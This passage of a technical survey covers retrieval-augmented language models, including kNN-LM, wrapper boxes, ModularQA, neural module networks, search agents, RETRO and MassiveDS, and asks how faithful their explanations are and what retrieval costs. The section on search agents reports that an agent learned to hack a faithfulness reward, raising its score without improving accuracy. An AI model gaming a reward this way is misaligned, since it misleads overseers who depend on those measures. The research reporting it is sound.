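The usual score for a language model is perplexity, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. A perplexity of 16 is equivalent to choosing among 16 equally likely words. On WikiText-103, kNN-LM lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, and adding a similar memory of the document being read lowered it to 15.79, a record at the time. Khandelwal and colleagues also took a model trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia and gave it a datastore built from 3 billion words. This more traceable design reached a perplexity of 13.73, lower than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion words.

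Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, tested whether the gain carries over to generating text. They had GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, continue the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages with and without a datastore. Retrieval lowered the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6 but did not consistently improve the automatic measures of text quality. The overlap between names in the generated text and in the real continuation, a rough measure of factual accuracy, was 0.14 without retrieval and 0.13 with it. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the plain model's text 51 percent of the time.

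The main reason is that retrieval improved the prediction for only 42 percent of words and worsened it for the rest. Perplexity can still improve because the gains can be much larger than the losses. If no neighbour has the right word, the mixture keeps 75 percent of the model's original probability for it. But a word that the model gave 0.001 and the neighbours gave 0.9 ends up at 0.226, more than 200 times its original probability. Perplexity averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so one such gain outweighs 18 words that each lose a quarter of their probability. A reader does not average this way and will notice the 18 worse words.

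Wang and colleagues also found that as the generated text grew longer, the neighbour probabilities spread out faster than the model's own probabilities. They suspect the search works less well when the context is the model's own writing, which differs from the human text in the datastore.

Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that the datastore helps most with rare patterns such as names and facts, based on examples they picked from cases where the neighbours did much better than the model. But in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) measured this over a whole test set and found that words occurring fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore got a lower probability, on average, from the neighbours than from the model. Most of the rarest words were not among the retrieved neighbours, so their neighbour probability was zero.

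Liu and Kim found that retrieval helped most on sentences with rare words. For relative clauses made up of rare words, it raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 41 to 70 percent. Their test measures only whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence, and a neighbour with the same structure can help with that even if it shares none of the words. The results are therefore consistent with the fact that predicting a rare name requires a stored example with that exact name.

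### Reasoning

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added datastores to three more capable models with seven to eight billion weights. One datastore combined Wikipedia with news and reviews, and the other held mathematics textbooks. Each lowered perplexity on text of its own kind. On other tasks the results were mixed, as these scores for Llama 2 with the Wikipedia datastore show:

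| Task | Model alone | With datastore |
|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews: positive or negative? | 74.55 | 76.95 |
| CommitmentBank: does one sentence follow from another? | 50.00 | 51.79 |
| Winogrande: what does a pronoun refer to? | 69.37 | 70.32 |
| HotpotQA: questions that need two Wikipedia passages | 22.72 | 22.53 |
| ARC-Challenge: school science questions | 41.81 | 38.31 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics problems | 14.83 | 12.05 |

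Geng and colleagues report that a datastore improved accuracy on eight of nine classification datasets, while the model alone usually did better on reasoning. Many of the differences in both directions were under one point, partly because $\lambda$ was only 0.1 or 0.2 in the settings they list. In one exception to the pattern, Llama 3's accuracy on RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 70.76 to 61.37 with the Wikipedia datastore. There is good evidence that the perplexity gain did not improve reasoning, but weaker evidence that retrieval seriously damages it.

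The individual failures are more informative, and they show how reading the neighbours can help explain an error. One question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets and asked for the number of instruments. The model alone correctly answered 11, but with the mathematics datastore it answered 10. Its neighbours included a scheduling problem with "a total completion time of" 10 and a sentence about strings of length 10. A reader can see that the system retrieved passages where a number comes next, and that none of them related to counting instruments. In another case, the model alone correctly named Tesco as the largest supermarket chain in the UK, but the system with retrieval named Asda after finding a news story in which "Supermarket giant" came just before "Asda".

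Neighbours can be just as irrelevant when the answer is right. On one set of film reviews, retrieving from the mathematics textbooks raised Llama 2's accuracy from 79.74 to 82.55. Geng and colleagues examined a review whose sentiment the model classified correctly only with this retrieval, and found that the retrieved words were positive by chance and came from passages unrelated to the review. Listing those passages would faithfully explain how the neighbours affected the decision, but it would not be a plausible explanation.

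To find out how much of the problem was poor retrieval, Geng and colleagues built datastores from the benchmarks themselves, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Llama 3's score on OpenbookQA, a set of school science questions, rose from 55.8 to 95.6. On HotpotQA it rose only from 25.1 to 49.9, so the system still often failed even when the correct answer was among the neighbours. In a separate test with the ordinary Wikipedia datastore, they searched for the $\lambda$ that made the correct answers to these two benchmarks most probable. The best value was close to 0, which effectively switches retrieval off.

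### Wrapper boxes

Classification is an easier setting because the system only has to choose among a few labels. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) went further than kNN-LM and based the whole classification decision on stored examples. They trained a neural network on a task in the usual way, then replaced its final classifier with a simple classic method, which they call a wrapper box. The wrapper box chooses the label from the vectors that the network computes just before the final classifier. With nearest neighbours, a new text gets the most common label among the most similar training examples. Other versions used a decision tree or grouped the training examples into two or three clusters.

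Su and colleagues compared wrapper boxes with the original networks at detecting toxic statements and at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made 48 comparisons per task, across three networks and four measures. The difference was statistically significant in 12.5 percent of comparisons for toxicity and 27 percent for sentence pairs, and the wrapper box did better in some of these. None of the significant differences involved the network Flan-T5-large.

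The individual measures still matter when choosing a system. On toxicity, a decision tree over vectors from the network DeBERTa-large barely changed overall accuracy, but it missed more toxic statements (recall fell by 11.9 percent) and raised fewer false alarms (precision rose by 5.6 percent). Only about a tenth of the 9,900 statements in the toxicity dataset were used for testing, so a moderate difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

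The neighbours' votes alone determine the decision, so there is no $(1-\lambda)$ part left to explain. This is close to what Rudin recommends, but the wrapper box replaces only the network's last step. Su and colleagues state that the examples explain the wrapper box and not the original network, which still produces the vectors and may decide differently.

They also tested whether someone could use the examples to contest a decision, by looking for a set of training examples whose removal would change it. For nearest neighbours, they always found such a set. Its median size was 211 examples for toxicity and about 78 for sentence pairs, so showing a user the five closest examples would mislead the user about how much the decision depended on those five. The test kept the vectors fixed, although the removed examples had helped to train the network that produced the vectors.

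### Why classification holds up

Su and colleagues expected wrapper boxes to perform well because of how the networks were trained. A network's original final layer is a linear classifier, so training pushes the vectors for different labels apart until a simple rule can separate them. After that, almost any nearby example has the right label, so it matters little which ones the system retrieves. This probably also explains why two or three clusters could replace hundreds of thousands of examples with only a small loss of accuracy.

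Deciding whether one sentence follows from another can take reasoning, and wrapper boxes mostly kept their accuracy on that task too. The network had already done the difficult part before it produced the vector. In the instrument problem, the system needed a stored context that was both similar and followed by 11, but similar contexts can be followed by any number. kNN-LM also uses vectors from a model trained to predict words in general, rather than to put problems with the same answer close together. This account fits the OpenbookQA result, where the score rose sharply once the datastore contained the answers, but no one has tested it directly by training vectors for a reasoning task and comparing the results.

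If this account is right, nearest-neighbour prediction works best where the encoder has already determined the answer. The neighbours don't show how the encoder did that, so they can explain only part of the prediction.

### Replacing the datastore with a network

Recent work has mostly tried to make kNN-LM use less storage and run faster. According to *MLP Memory* (2025), a datastore for WikiText-103 takes up nearly 500 gigabytes even with GPT-2 small, and the system has to search it for every word. *MLP Memory* and *Memory Decoder* (2025) therefore train a second, smaller network to imitate the neighbour probabilities. According to *Memory Decoder*, the result keeps the reasoning ability of an ordinary model. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) and *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) develop the same idea, using retrieval only to prepare training targets.

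Khandelwal and colleagues tried a simpler method in 2019. They trained a network to memorize the text itself and mixed its predictions with the original model's, but this improved perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. Imitating the neighbours' probabilities works better, but systems that do this have no neighbours to list when they answer. In *Memory Decoder* and *MLP Memory*, the final prediction is still a weighted mixture, so a person can calculate how much of it came from the memory network, but can no longer trace that part to stored sentences as they could in kNN-LM.

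## ModularQA and neural module networks: whether named parts do what their names say

kNN-LM and wrapper boxes leave the difficult part of a prediction to a neural network. Modular systems try to make that part readable by splitting it into named steps. ModularQA passes questions and answers in plain English between programs that already exist. Neural module networks use small networks that train together, and those often turn out to do something other than what their names suggest.

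### Splitting a question

Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *Text Modular Networks*, proposed breaking a hard question into simpler ones that existing models can already answer. Their working system, ModularQA, has three parts:

- a next-question generator, which is a language model that writes one sub-question at a time and chooses which of the other two parts should answer it;
- a question-answering model that copies short answers out of a passage;
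- a calculator, written in ordinary Python code, that can subtract numbers or dates, compare them, or take a percentage away from 100.

If $q_c$ is the original question and $p$ the passage, each round consists of

$$(t_i, q_i) = D(q_c, q_1, a_1, \dots, q_{i-1}, a_{i-1}), \qquad a_i = A_{t_i}(q_i, p)$$

The generator $D$ reads everything asked and answered so far, then produces the next sub-question $q_i$ and the name $t_i$ of the part that should answer it. That part, $A_{t_i}$, returns the answer $a_i$.

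One question asks, "How many years did it take for the services sector to rebound?" The passage mentions that the sector shrank by 7.8 percent in 2002 before rebounding in 2003. ModularQA handles it like this:

1. The generator writes "In what year did the services sector rebound?" and the question-answering model returns 2003.
2. The generator writes "When did the services sector start to take a dip?" and the question-answering model returns 2002.
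3. The generator writes `diff(2003, 2002)` and the calculator returns 1.
4. The generator writes an end marker, and the system gives the last answer, 1.

The original question does not mention a dip. Earlier systems took their sub-questions from the original wording, so they could not have generated the second one.

Khot and colleagues trained the generator without human-written decompositions by working backwards from the known answers. For example, if the answer was 1, a program looked for pairs of numbers in the passage that differ by 1, and another model wrote questions that those numbers would answer. This could produce misleading training examples, since two unrelated numbers can also differ by 1. But in a sample of 40 questions, ModularQA answered 28 correctly, and 93 percent of those answers came with a valid chain of reasoning.

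The calculator receives only 2003 and 2002, so those two numbers fully explain why it returned 1. The sub-questions and answers don't explain how the question-answering model found 2002 in the passage, or why the generator produced a question about a dip.

### Accuracy and human ratings

Khot and colleagues tested ModularQA on HotpotQA and DROP, a set of questions that require arithmetic or comparison over a paragraph. The scores below are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the expected one. The end-to-end model is NumNet+V2 for DROP and Quark for HotpotQA.

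| Test | ModularQA | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | 87.9 | 91.6 |
| DROP, with a fifth of the training questions | 87.0 | 85.4 |
| DROP, with slightly altered test questions | 63.3 | 56.2 |
| HotpotQA | 61.8 | 75.5 |

The DROP rows cover only the question types ModularQA can handle, which account for 2,973 of the 9,536 questions in the development set. ModularQA has no module for counting touchdowns, for example. The gap on all of DROP would therefore be far larger than the 3.7 points in the first row.

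On HotpotQA, which had no such filter, the gap is 13.7 points. Khot and colleagues suspect that Quark exploits shortcuts in the dataset. They also found that 65 percent of ModularQA's errors came from sub-questions with several answers or a yes-or-no answer, which its modules cannot produce. Much of the gap may therefore come from missing modules, and adding them would not make the system less readable.

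The printed chain also doesn't show the search that produced it or why that chain was chosen. ModularQA tries many chains and keeps the one with the best score, which comes partly from a neural network trained to recognize chains that end in the right answer. When Khot and colleagues made it take the most likely sub-question at each step instead, its DROP score fell from 87.9 to 60.2.

Crowdworkers compared ModularQA's explanations with those of DecompRC, an earlier system that also splits questions. Over 155 questions, they found ModularQA's explanations easier to understand in 78 percent of cases, trusted its answer more in 67 percent and preferred its explanation in 68 percent. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed to readers, but not whether they were faithful to how each system reached its answer.

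### Modules trained only on the final answer

ModularQA's question-answering model was trained to answer questions before Khot and colleagues put it in the system. The modules in a neural module network usually have no such prior training. The network represents a question as a program built from named modules, each a small neural network, and training adjusts all the modules together to produce the correct final answer.

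Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, give the example of a photograph and the sentence "All the dogs are black." The program is

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The `find` module should mark every dog, `filter` should keep the black ones, and the sentence is true if the two counts match. One dog in the photograph is not black, and the network correctly answers "false". But its `find[dogs]` step misses one of the dogs because `find` does some of the filtering that `filter` is meant to do. A reader of the program would wrongly believe that the system had located all the dogs. When such a network gives a wrong answer, the intermediate outputs also don't reliably show which module caused it.

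To measure how common this is, Subramanian and colleagues had experts mark the correct output of each module for 536 examples from NLVR2, a test in which a system judges whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. They compared these marks with the regions to which the module gave a probability above 0.5, using an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed objects and false ones. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the software that proposes regions overlooks some objects. The most accurate module network scored 0.11, although its answers were right 71.2 percent of the time, close to the 71.7 percent for LXMERT, a comparable network without modules.

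For text, they marked the passage words that each module should select in 215 DROP questions, and scored each module by

$$I = -\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j$$

Here $s_i$ is one of the correct stretches of text and $p_j$ is the probability the module gives to word $j$. A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a module adds 0.69 to the score if it puts half its probability on a correct stretch, and 4.6 if it puts a hundredth there.

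Both measures compare a module's output with what a person would expect, so a module scores badly if it does its labelled job poorly, as well as if it does a different job. Even in the most faithful visual network, `find` averaged 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins, probably because safety pins are rare in the data. But poor performance at the labelled job can't explain every case. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities for most regions and `count` still returned the correct number, three, so `count` must have got its information some other way.

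### Getting modules to do their jobs

The module could do the finding and filtering itself because its designers had given it direct access to the image's visual features. Subramanian and colleagues replaced it with a version that receives only the probabilities from the module below and how much the regions overlap, so `find` and `filter` had to do more of that work.

Modules also picked up unintended information from the rest of the sentence, because a word's vector carries traces of its neighbours, as in ColBERT. For one sentence that mentioned eating, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. Subramanian and colleagues addressed this by hiding the rest of the sentence from the module. They also trained `find` and `filter` beforehand on simple questions with known correct regions.

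| Network for photographs | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (best possible 0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| `count` can see the image | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| `count` sees only probabilities and overlaps | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Same, with the other words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Same, with early training instead | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Same, with both | 68.7 | 0.47 |

Subramanian and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, and 2.5 points is small compared with a fourfold increase in the faithfulness score. But even the best network's score is only about half the maximum, so a person reading its program would often be wrong about what a module had selected.

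On DROP, training some modules on their intermediate outputs improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) without reducing accuracy (65.3 before, 65.7 after). One version of the text network included `extract-answer`, a module that picks an answer straight from the passage and bypasses every other step. Removing it improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered accuracy from 63.5 to 60.8. A designer who wants the highest accuracy therefore has a reason to keep an opaque module.

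More faithful modules did not reliably generalize better to new kinds of question. When the DROP network was trained on questions about maximums and tested on ones about minimums, training on intermediate outputs raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. But on photographs, the least faithful network tended to generalize best.

### How much the labels explain

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more general argument about labels in a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Wentworth starts with a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand, but its mathematics doesn't depend on the labels. The same structure could describe how season affects exercise and bedroom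 temperature, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Replacing every label with a random string would leave the model's content unchanged but make it look much less interpretable.

Wentworth takes interpreting a model to mean working out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. A variable labelled "tree" may not track trees, so someone still has to check, just as they would for an unlabelled neuron in a network. Wentworth concludes that logical and probabilistic models are no more interpretable than neural networks, and adds that our ignorance is at least obvious with neural networks.

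The dogs example comes close to demonstrating the first part of this argument, since the module was called `find` the whole time. It supports the conclusion less well, because Subramanian and colleagues knew from the label what to test and what to train the module to do. With an unlabelled neuron, a researcher must first guess what it does. Some labels are also based on more than a designer's hopes. Anyone can read the code for ModularQA's `diff` and confirm that it subtracts, and a variable called "season" that takes its value from a calendar does represent the season.

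A reviewer in LessWrong's annual review agreed with the post's main point but thought its title too strong, because a model's size also affects how interpretable it is. A method that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, basically neither is interpretable. The reviewer suggested that the post should have distinguished today's probabilistic models, which typically have a handful of readable parameters, from versions scaled up to general intelligence, which would have billions of unlabelled parts inferred from data.

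This reply applies only partly to ModularQA. The system has only three modules, but two of them are neural networks with hundreds of millions of weights each.

### Errors across several steps

Splitting a task also creates more places for it to go wrong. If each of three steps succeeds 90 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all three succeed is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

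or about 73 percent. With ten such steps it is 35 percent. An end-to-end model that has to combine three facts may run into the same problem, though nobody can count its steps.

In practice, steps seldom fail independently, because a confusing passage can cause errors at every step. A wrong step also doesn't always make the answer wrong. One DROP question asks how many days passed between the Sendling Christmas massacre and the Battle of Aidenbach. ModularQA found the dates 25 December 1705 and 8 January 1706, and the calculator correctly returned 14. If the question-answering model had dated both events a year too late, the calculator would still have returned 14.

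The trail is most useful for deciding what to fix. An overall success rate of 73 percent could come from three steps at 90 percent each, or from steps at 99, 95 and 78 percent. In the second case a developer should work on the last step, but could not tell from the final answers alone which case it was. Khot and colleagues used ModularQA's trails on DROP to trace 53 percent of the errors to how it split the question and 33 percent to the parts that answered.

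Locating a failure is harder in newer systems, where several language models with assigned roles (agents) exchange long messages. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested automated ways of finding the cause on failure logs from 127 such systems. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for identifying the decisive step was right 14.2 percent of the time.

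Those logs recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had been given to read, which was part of the trouble. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded both for 220 failed runs of three systems. A language model that could search the full record named the right component in 66 percent of cases and the right step in 30 percent, compared with 54 and 17 percent when it had only the agents' outputs. Letting it re-run the system from a suspected step raised the step figure to 33 percent. The model was also given the correct answer to each task, which a developer often would not have. Without that answer, it scored 59 and 26 percent with the full record.

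These results come from automated methods using models that have since been surpassed, and a developer who knows the system may do better. But Chen and colleagues' human experts also disagreed fairly often at first about which step was to blame. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it, the benchmark attributes the failure to the checker, though someone could reasonably blame the agent that invented the fact.

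### Search agents

In Search-R1 and ReSearch, a single language model does the work that ModularQA divides among modules. It writes down its thoughts, sends a query to a search engine, reads the results, and repeats this until it is ready to answer. The record resembles that of a modular system, with labelled blocks for thoughts, searches, retrieved information and the answer. But training mainly rewards a correct final answer, so, as with neural module networks, little in the training requires each block to perform the function its label describes.

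Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, checked three connections in these records:

1. whether each search follows from the thought before it;
2. whether the thought after a search takes account of what the search returned;
3. whether the last thought contains the answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, judged the first two, and a text match determined the third. The table shows results on HotpotQA, as percentages, for agents with about seven billion weights, including a third agent, DeSA, and a version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for following the required format.

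| Agent | Correct answers | Search follows from thought | Thought uses results | Thought contains answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |

The weakest connection in Search-R1 and ReSearch is between the retrieved text and the next thought. Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness, because the two versions of Search-R1 answer almost equally well even though the second version's thoughts rarely contain the answer. Xu and colleagues examined the second version's records and found that it often searched again without discussing the previous results, until it reached the search limit and had to answer.

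They then trained Search-R1 again with VERITAS, a method that adds small rewards for passing the checks. A smaller model, trained to imitate an earlier Claude model's judgments, scored whether thoughts used the retrieved information. With a reward for this check alone, the average score on it over seven question sets rose from 60.8 to 69.7 percent, and correct answers rose from 43.1 to 44.7 percent.

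The accuracy gain is easier to trust than the gain in faithfulness to retrieved information, because the model that rewarded faithfulness during training also measured the improvement. That model agreed with a human rater on 91 of 100 examples, but the rater was one of the researchers. Xu and colleagues also report that the agent learned to "hack the faithfulness reward" when they applied it from the start of training instead of phasing it in after the first pass through the data. The agent's faithfulness score reached 76.6 percent, but its accuracy stayed at 43.3 percent.

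All three checks compare pieces of text. An agent could use a passage without writing about it, or write about a passage and then answer from parametric memory. The same doubt applies to the reasoning an end-to-end model writes out. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on robots that write out their reasoning before they act, distinguishes behavioral faithfulness, which a person can assess from the record, from mechanistic faithfulness, which can be tested only by changing a step and seeing what happens. VERITAS measures and rewards behavioral faithfulness.

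Other researchers have built tests that do intervene. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one of an agent's thoughts with a contradictory one, runs the agent again from that point and compares the answers. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes deleting one of the ten documents a search returned and replaying the rest of the run, keeping everything earlier the same. The paper attributes any later difference to the missing document alone. That holds if the agent would otherwise have repeated itself exactly. If the agent chooses its words partly at random, the test needs several replays with the document left in, to measure how much its behaviour varies anyway. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, since one of the other nine documents may contain the same fact.

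## RETRO and MassiveDS: what retrieval costs in accuracy, storage and speed

The systems described so far searched a few billion words at most, while RETRO and MassiveDS each searched well over a trillion tokens. RETRO used a network built for retrieval, and MassiveDS used ordinary language models. Their results quantify much of what a designer gains and gives up by adding retrieval.

### How RETRO feeds text into the network

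Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, described RETRO, a language model that searches its database again after every 64 tokens. It works as follows:

1. Before training, BERT reads each 64-token chunk of the database and produces one vector for it. The system stores this vector with the chunk and the 64 tokens that follow it in the original document.
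2. The system splits the text the model is working on into chunks of the same length. When a chunk is complete, the system finds the stored chunks with the closest vectors and retrieves them along with their continuations.
3. A small network called the encoder turns the retrieved text into one vector per token.
4. While the main network predicts the next chunk, it draws on those vectors through a step called cross-attention. The largest RETRO model does this in nine of its 32 layers.

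Suppose the model is continuing a paragraph about German reunification, and the database contains a news article with a very similar paragraph. The system retrieves that paragraph and the next 64 tokens of the article, which may include the words the model has to predict.

In cross-attention, each token of the new text takes a weighted average of information from the retrieved tokens. If $y_j$ is the vector of retrieved token $j$, and $s_j$ is a learned score for how relevant it is to the current token, the result is

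$$\sum_j \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}} \, V y_j$$

where $V$ is a set of learned weights. kNN-LM's formula has the same shape, with minus the distance in place of $s_j$. But in kNN-LM each share goes directly to a word and becomes part of its final probability. In RETRO the average is a vector that passes through the remaining layers, which may strengthen it, ignore it or mix it with parametric memory. A person can list the chunks that RETRO retrieved, but can't add up their contributions to a word.

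According to the paper's abstract, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 with 25 times fewer weights. The evidence is slightly indirect because Borgeaud and colleagues didn't include GPT-3 in their comparison. They tested a RETRO model with 7.5 billion weights against Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) on the Pile, a collection of many kinds of text, and left out GPT-3 because both larger models outperform it on almost every part of the collection. RETRO predicted the text better than both on most parts. On mathematics problems and technical chat logs, it did no better than a model of similar size without retrieval, probably because the retrieved chunks didn't help.

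These scores measure how well a model predicts text, and kNN-LM showed that prediction can improve without making the answers better. RETRO did answer questions better than the similar model without retrieval, scoring 45.5 percent on Natural Questions compared with 30.4. It scored slightly below the much smaller ColBERT-QA and further below Fusion-in-Decoder, which also gives a language model many retrieved passages and scored 51.4. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that RETRO relied too little on the text it retrieved.

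### How much of the gain was copying

Borgeaud and colleagues knew that RETRO could copy from its database. But retrieval still helped on passages that shared at most eight consecutive tokens with the retrieved text, so they argued that RETRO also learned something more general from that text.

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, looked at which words in such passages improved. They built a smaller RETRO, with 425 million weights, and ran it with retrieval switched on and off. For each token they calculated

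$$\Delta L = \ln p_{\text{on}} - \ln p_{\text{off}}$$

where $p_{\text{on}}$ and $p_{\text{off}}$ are the probabilities the model gave to the correct token in the two conditions. If retrieval raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the difference is 1.39. If retrieval lowers the probability, the difference is negative.

They then sorted the tokens by overlap. A token's overlap is the length of the longest run of tokens that ends with it and also appears in a retrieved chunk. Suppose each word is one token and a retrieved chunk contains "the capital of Germany is Berlin". If the model has to predict the same sentence, "Berlin" has an overlap of six. In "Everyone loves Berlin", it has an overlap of one.

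Almost all of the improvement came from tokens with some overlap. Among tokens that appeared in no retrieved chunk, retrieval helped some and hurt others, and on balance made predictions slightly worse. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) similarly found that RETRO's improvement on a chunk depended considerably more on how many tokens the chunk shared with the retrieved text than on how close the two were in meaning.

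This is good evidence that retrieved text did little to improve predictions of words it did not contain. It doesn't prove that RETRO only copies strings. If the model used a passage to work out that Berlin is the capital and then wrote "Berlin", that token would also count as overlap. The replication was small, with about 2.5 percent as much text as the original.

Copied text is the easiest part of an output to explain. If a run of words matches a retrieved chunk and becomes much less probable when retrieval is off, the chunk is very likely the source of the wording. Switching retrieval off removes every chunk at once, so when several contain the same words, an experimenter has to remove them one at a time to identify the source. Words that appear in no retrieved chunk come mostly from the network's weights. Borgeaud and colleagues wrote that retrieval makes a model more interpretable because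 people can view and change the retrieved text. Judging by Norlund and colleagues' evidence, this is true for only some of the words in an output.

### MassiveDS: more text for an ordinary model

RETRO's database was private and worked only with a specially designed network. Shao, He and colleagues built MassiveDS, a public datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens that works with existing language models (*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, 2024). About 83 percent of it is web pages. The rest includes books, scientific papers, Wikipedia, code, forum questions and mathematics.

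MassiveDS uses single-vector retrieval, with a 177-million-parameter retriever and 256-word passages. It puts the three closest passages before the question in the model's input.

To measure how accuracy depends on the size of the datastore, Shao and colleagues searched the full datastore once and kept a long list of passages for each question. They could then imitate a datastore one tenth the size by keeping a random tenth of the passages on each list and giving the model the best three that remained. This took less than a tenth of the computation needed to build and search a separate index for every size.

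The table shows accuracy, in percent, for the version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights.

| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | All of MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: trivia questions | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions: search queries | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA: medical exam questions | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

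Retrieval helped most with factual questions, and much of that help came from Wikipedia, which makes up only about 2 percent of MassiveDS. The other trillion or so tokens did not improve the score on Natural Questions. The answers to those questions come from the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia that the Wikipedia-only datastore used, so this test could hardly have shown a benefit from more text. On TriviaQA, whose answers come from the web as well as Wikipedia, the additional text raised the score by 4.4 points.

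The gains on the two exams, MMLU and MedQA, were much smaller. A small model with retrieval could beat a larger model without it on factual questions, but not on the exams. Pythia, an older and weaker family of models, stayed close to random guessing on both exams even with retrieval. Shao and colleagues suggest that the exams depend more on reasoning and that MassiveDS contains few of the textbooks and medical articles that would help. Their results can't separate these two explanations, but a datastore of books alone did best on MedQA, at 39.8 percent, which is weak evidence for the second.

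They also checked for copying by removing every passage that shared eight consecutive words with the text the model had to predict. Retrieval still improved perplexity, but by much less, while scores on Natural Questions hardly changed. Copied phrases therefore account for much of the improvement in predicting text, as Norlund and colleagues found for RETRO, but long ones don't account for the improvement in answering questions.

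### What retrieval costs

The index is usually much larger than the text. kNN-LM stores a vector for every token, which Borgeaud and colleagues calculate would take 15 terabytes for the four billion tokens of Wikipedia. RETRO stores one vector per chunk and needs 215 gigabytes for the same text, or about 54 bytes per token. That is still around ten times the size of the text. The index for RETRO's full database takes 93 terabytes.

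RETRO searches its whole database in about 10 milliseconds, using a method that finds approximately the nearest vectors. It searches once per chunk, so writing 640 tokens from scratch takes nine searches, or about 90 milliseconds, which Borgeaud and colleagues consider negligible next to the time the network takes to generate the text. The searches were too slow to run during training, so they ran them all in advance and saved the results.

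Ordinary models, unlike RETRO, take the retrieved passages as part of their input. Three 256-word passages add roughly 1,000 tokens to each question. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest current models. The passages would add about 0.8 cents per question, not counting the search.

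As long as the retriever stays the same, a maintainer can add a page by running the retriever's encoder over it and storing the new vectors. According to Borgeaud and colleagues, updating a database takes orders of magnitude less compute than retraining a model. But a new retriever produces different vectors, so changing it means rebuilding the whole index. For this reason, Shao and colleagues ran their full study with only one retriever. Deleting a page stops RETRO from retrieving it, but RETRO was trained on text from the same collection, so its weights may retain some of what the page said.

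Retrieval can also fail. To measure how much accuracy they lost this way, Shao and colleagues retrieved 500 passages per question and re-sorted them with an "oracle", a program that is given the correct answer and moves passages containing it to the top. Accuracy was clearly higher than with their best real re-ranking method, so a passage with the answer was often among the 500 but not among the three the model received.

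The engineering effort is harder to measure. A developer who calls a single model sends a question and gets an answer. With retrieval, someone also has to collect the text, remove duplicates, split it into passages, build and host the index, and decide how many passages to use. A change to one part can affect the others, so the developer has to test them together again. RETRO also requires changes to the network, which may be why most systems now simply add passages to the input.

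### What retrieval saves

The largest saving is in model size. Borgeaud and colleagues estimate that retrieval improved RETRO's predictions about as much as making the network ten times larger would have. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, with fewer than 100 billion tokens of MassiveDS to search and no extra training, outperformed the 13-billion-weight version without retrieval. It also beat Llama 3, a newer, more capable model of about its own size.

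Indexing text also takes much less computation than training on it. The retriever is a small network that processes each token only once. By the usual estimate, training a network on a token takes three times as much computation as running it on that token, so training a seven-billion-weight model takes about 120 times as much per token as indexing with MassiveDS's retriever. When Shao and colleagues gave models with and without retrieval the same total computation for training and indexing, those with retrieval did better.

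That comparison left out the compute needed to answer questions. Retrieval adds a search and a longer input to every question, but a smaller model uses less compute per token. Shao and colleagues left the question of which effect is larger to later research. The answer depends on how many questions the system receives, because the saving in training compute happens only once.

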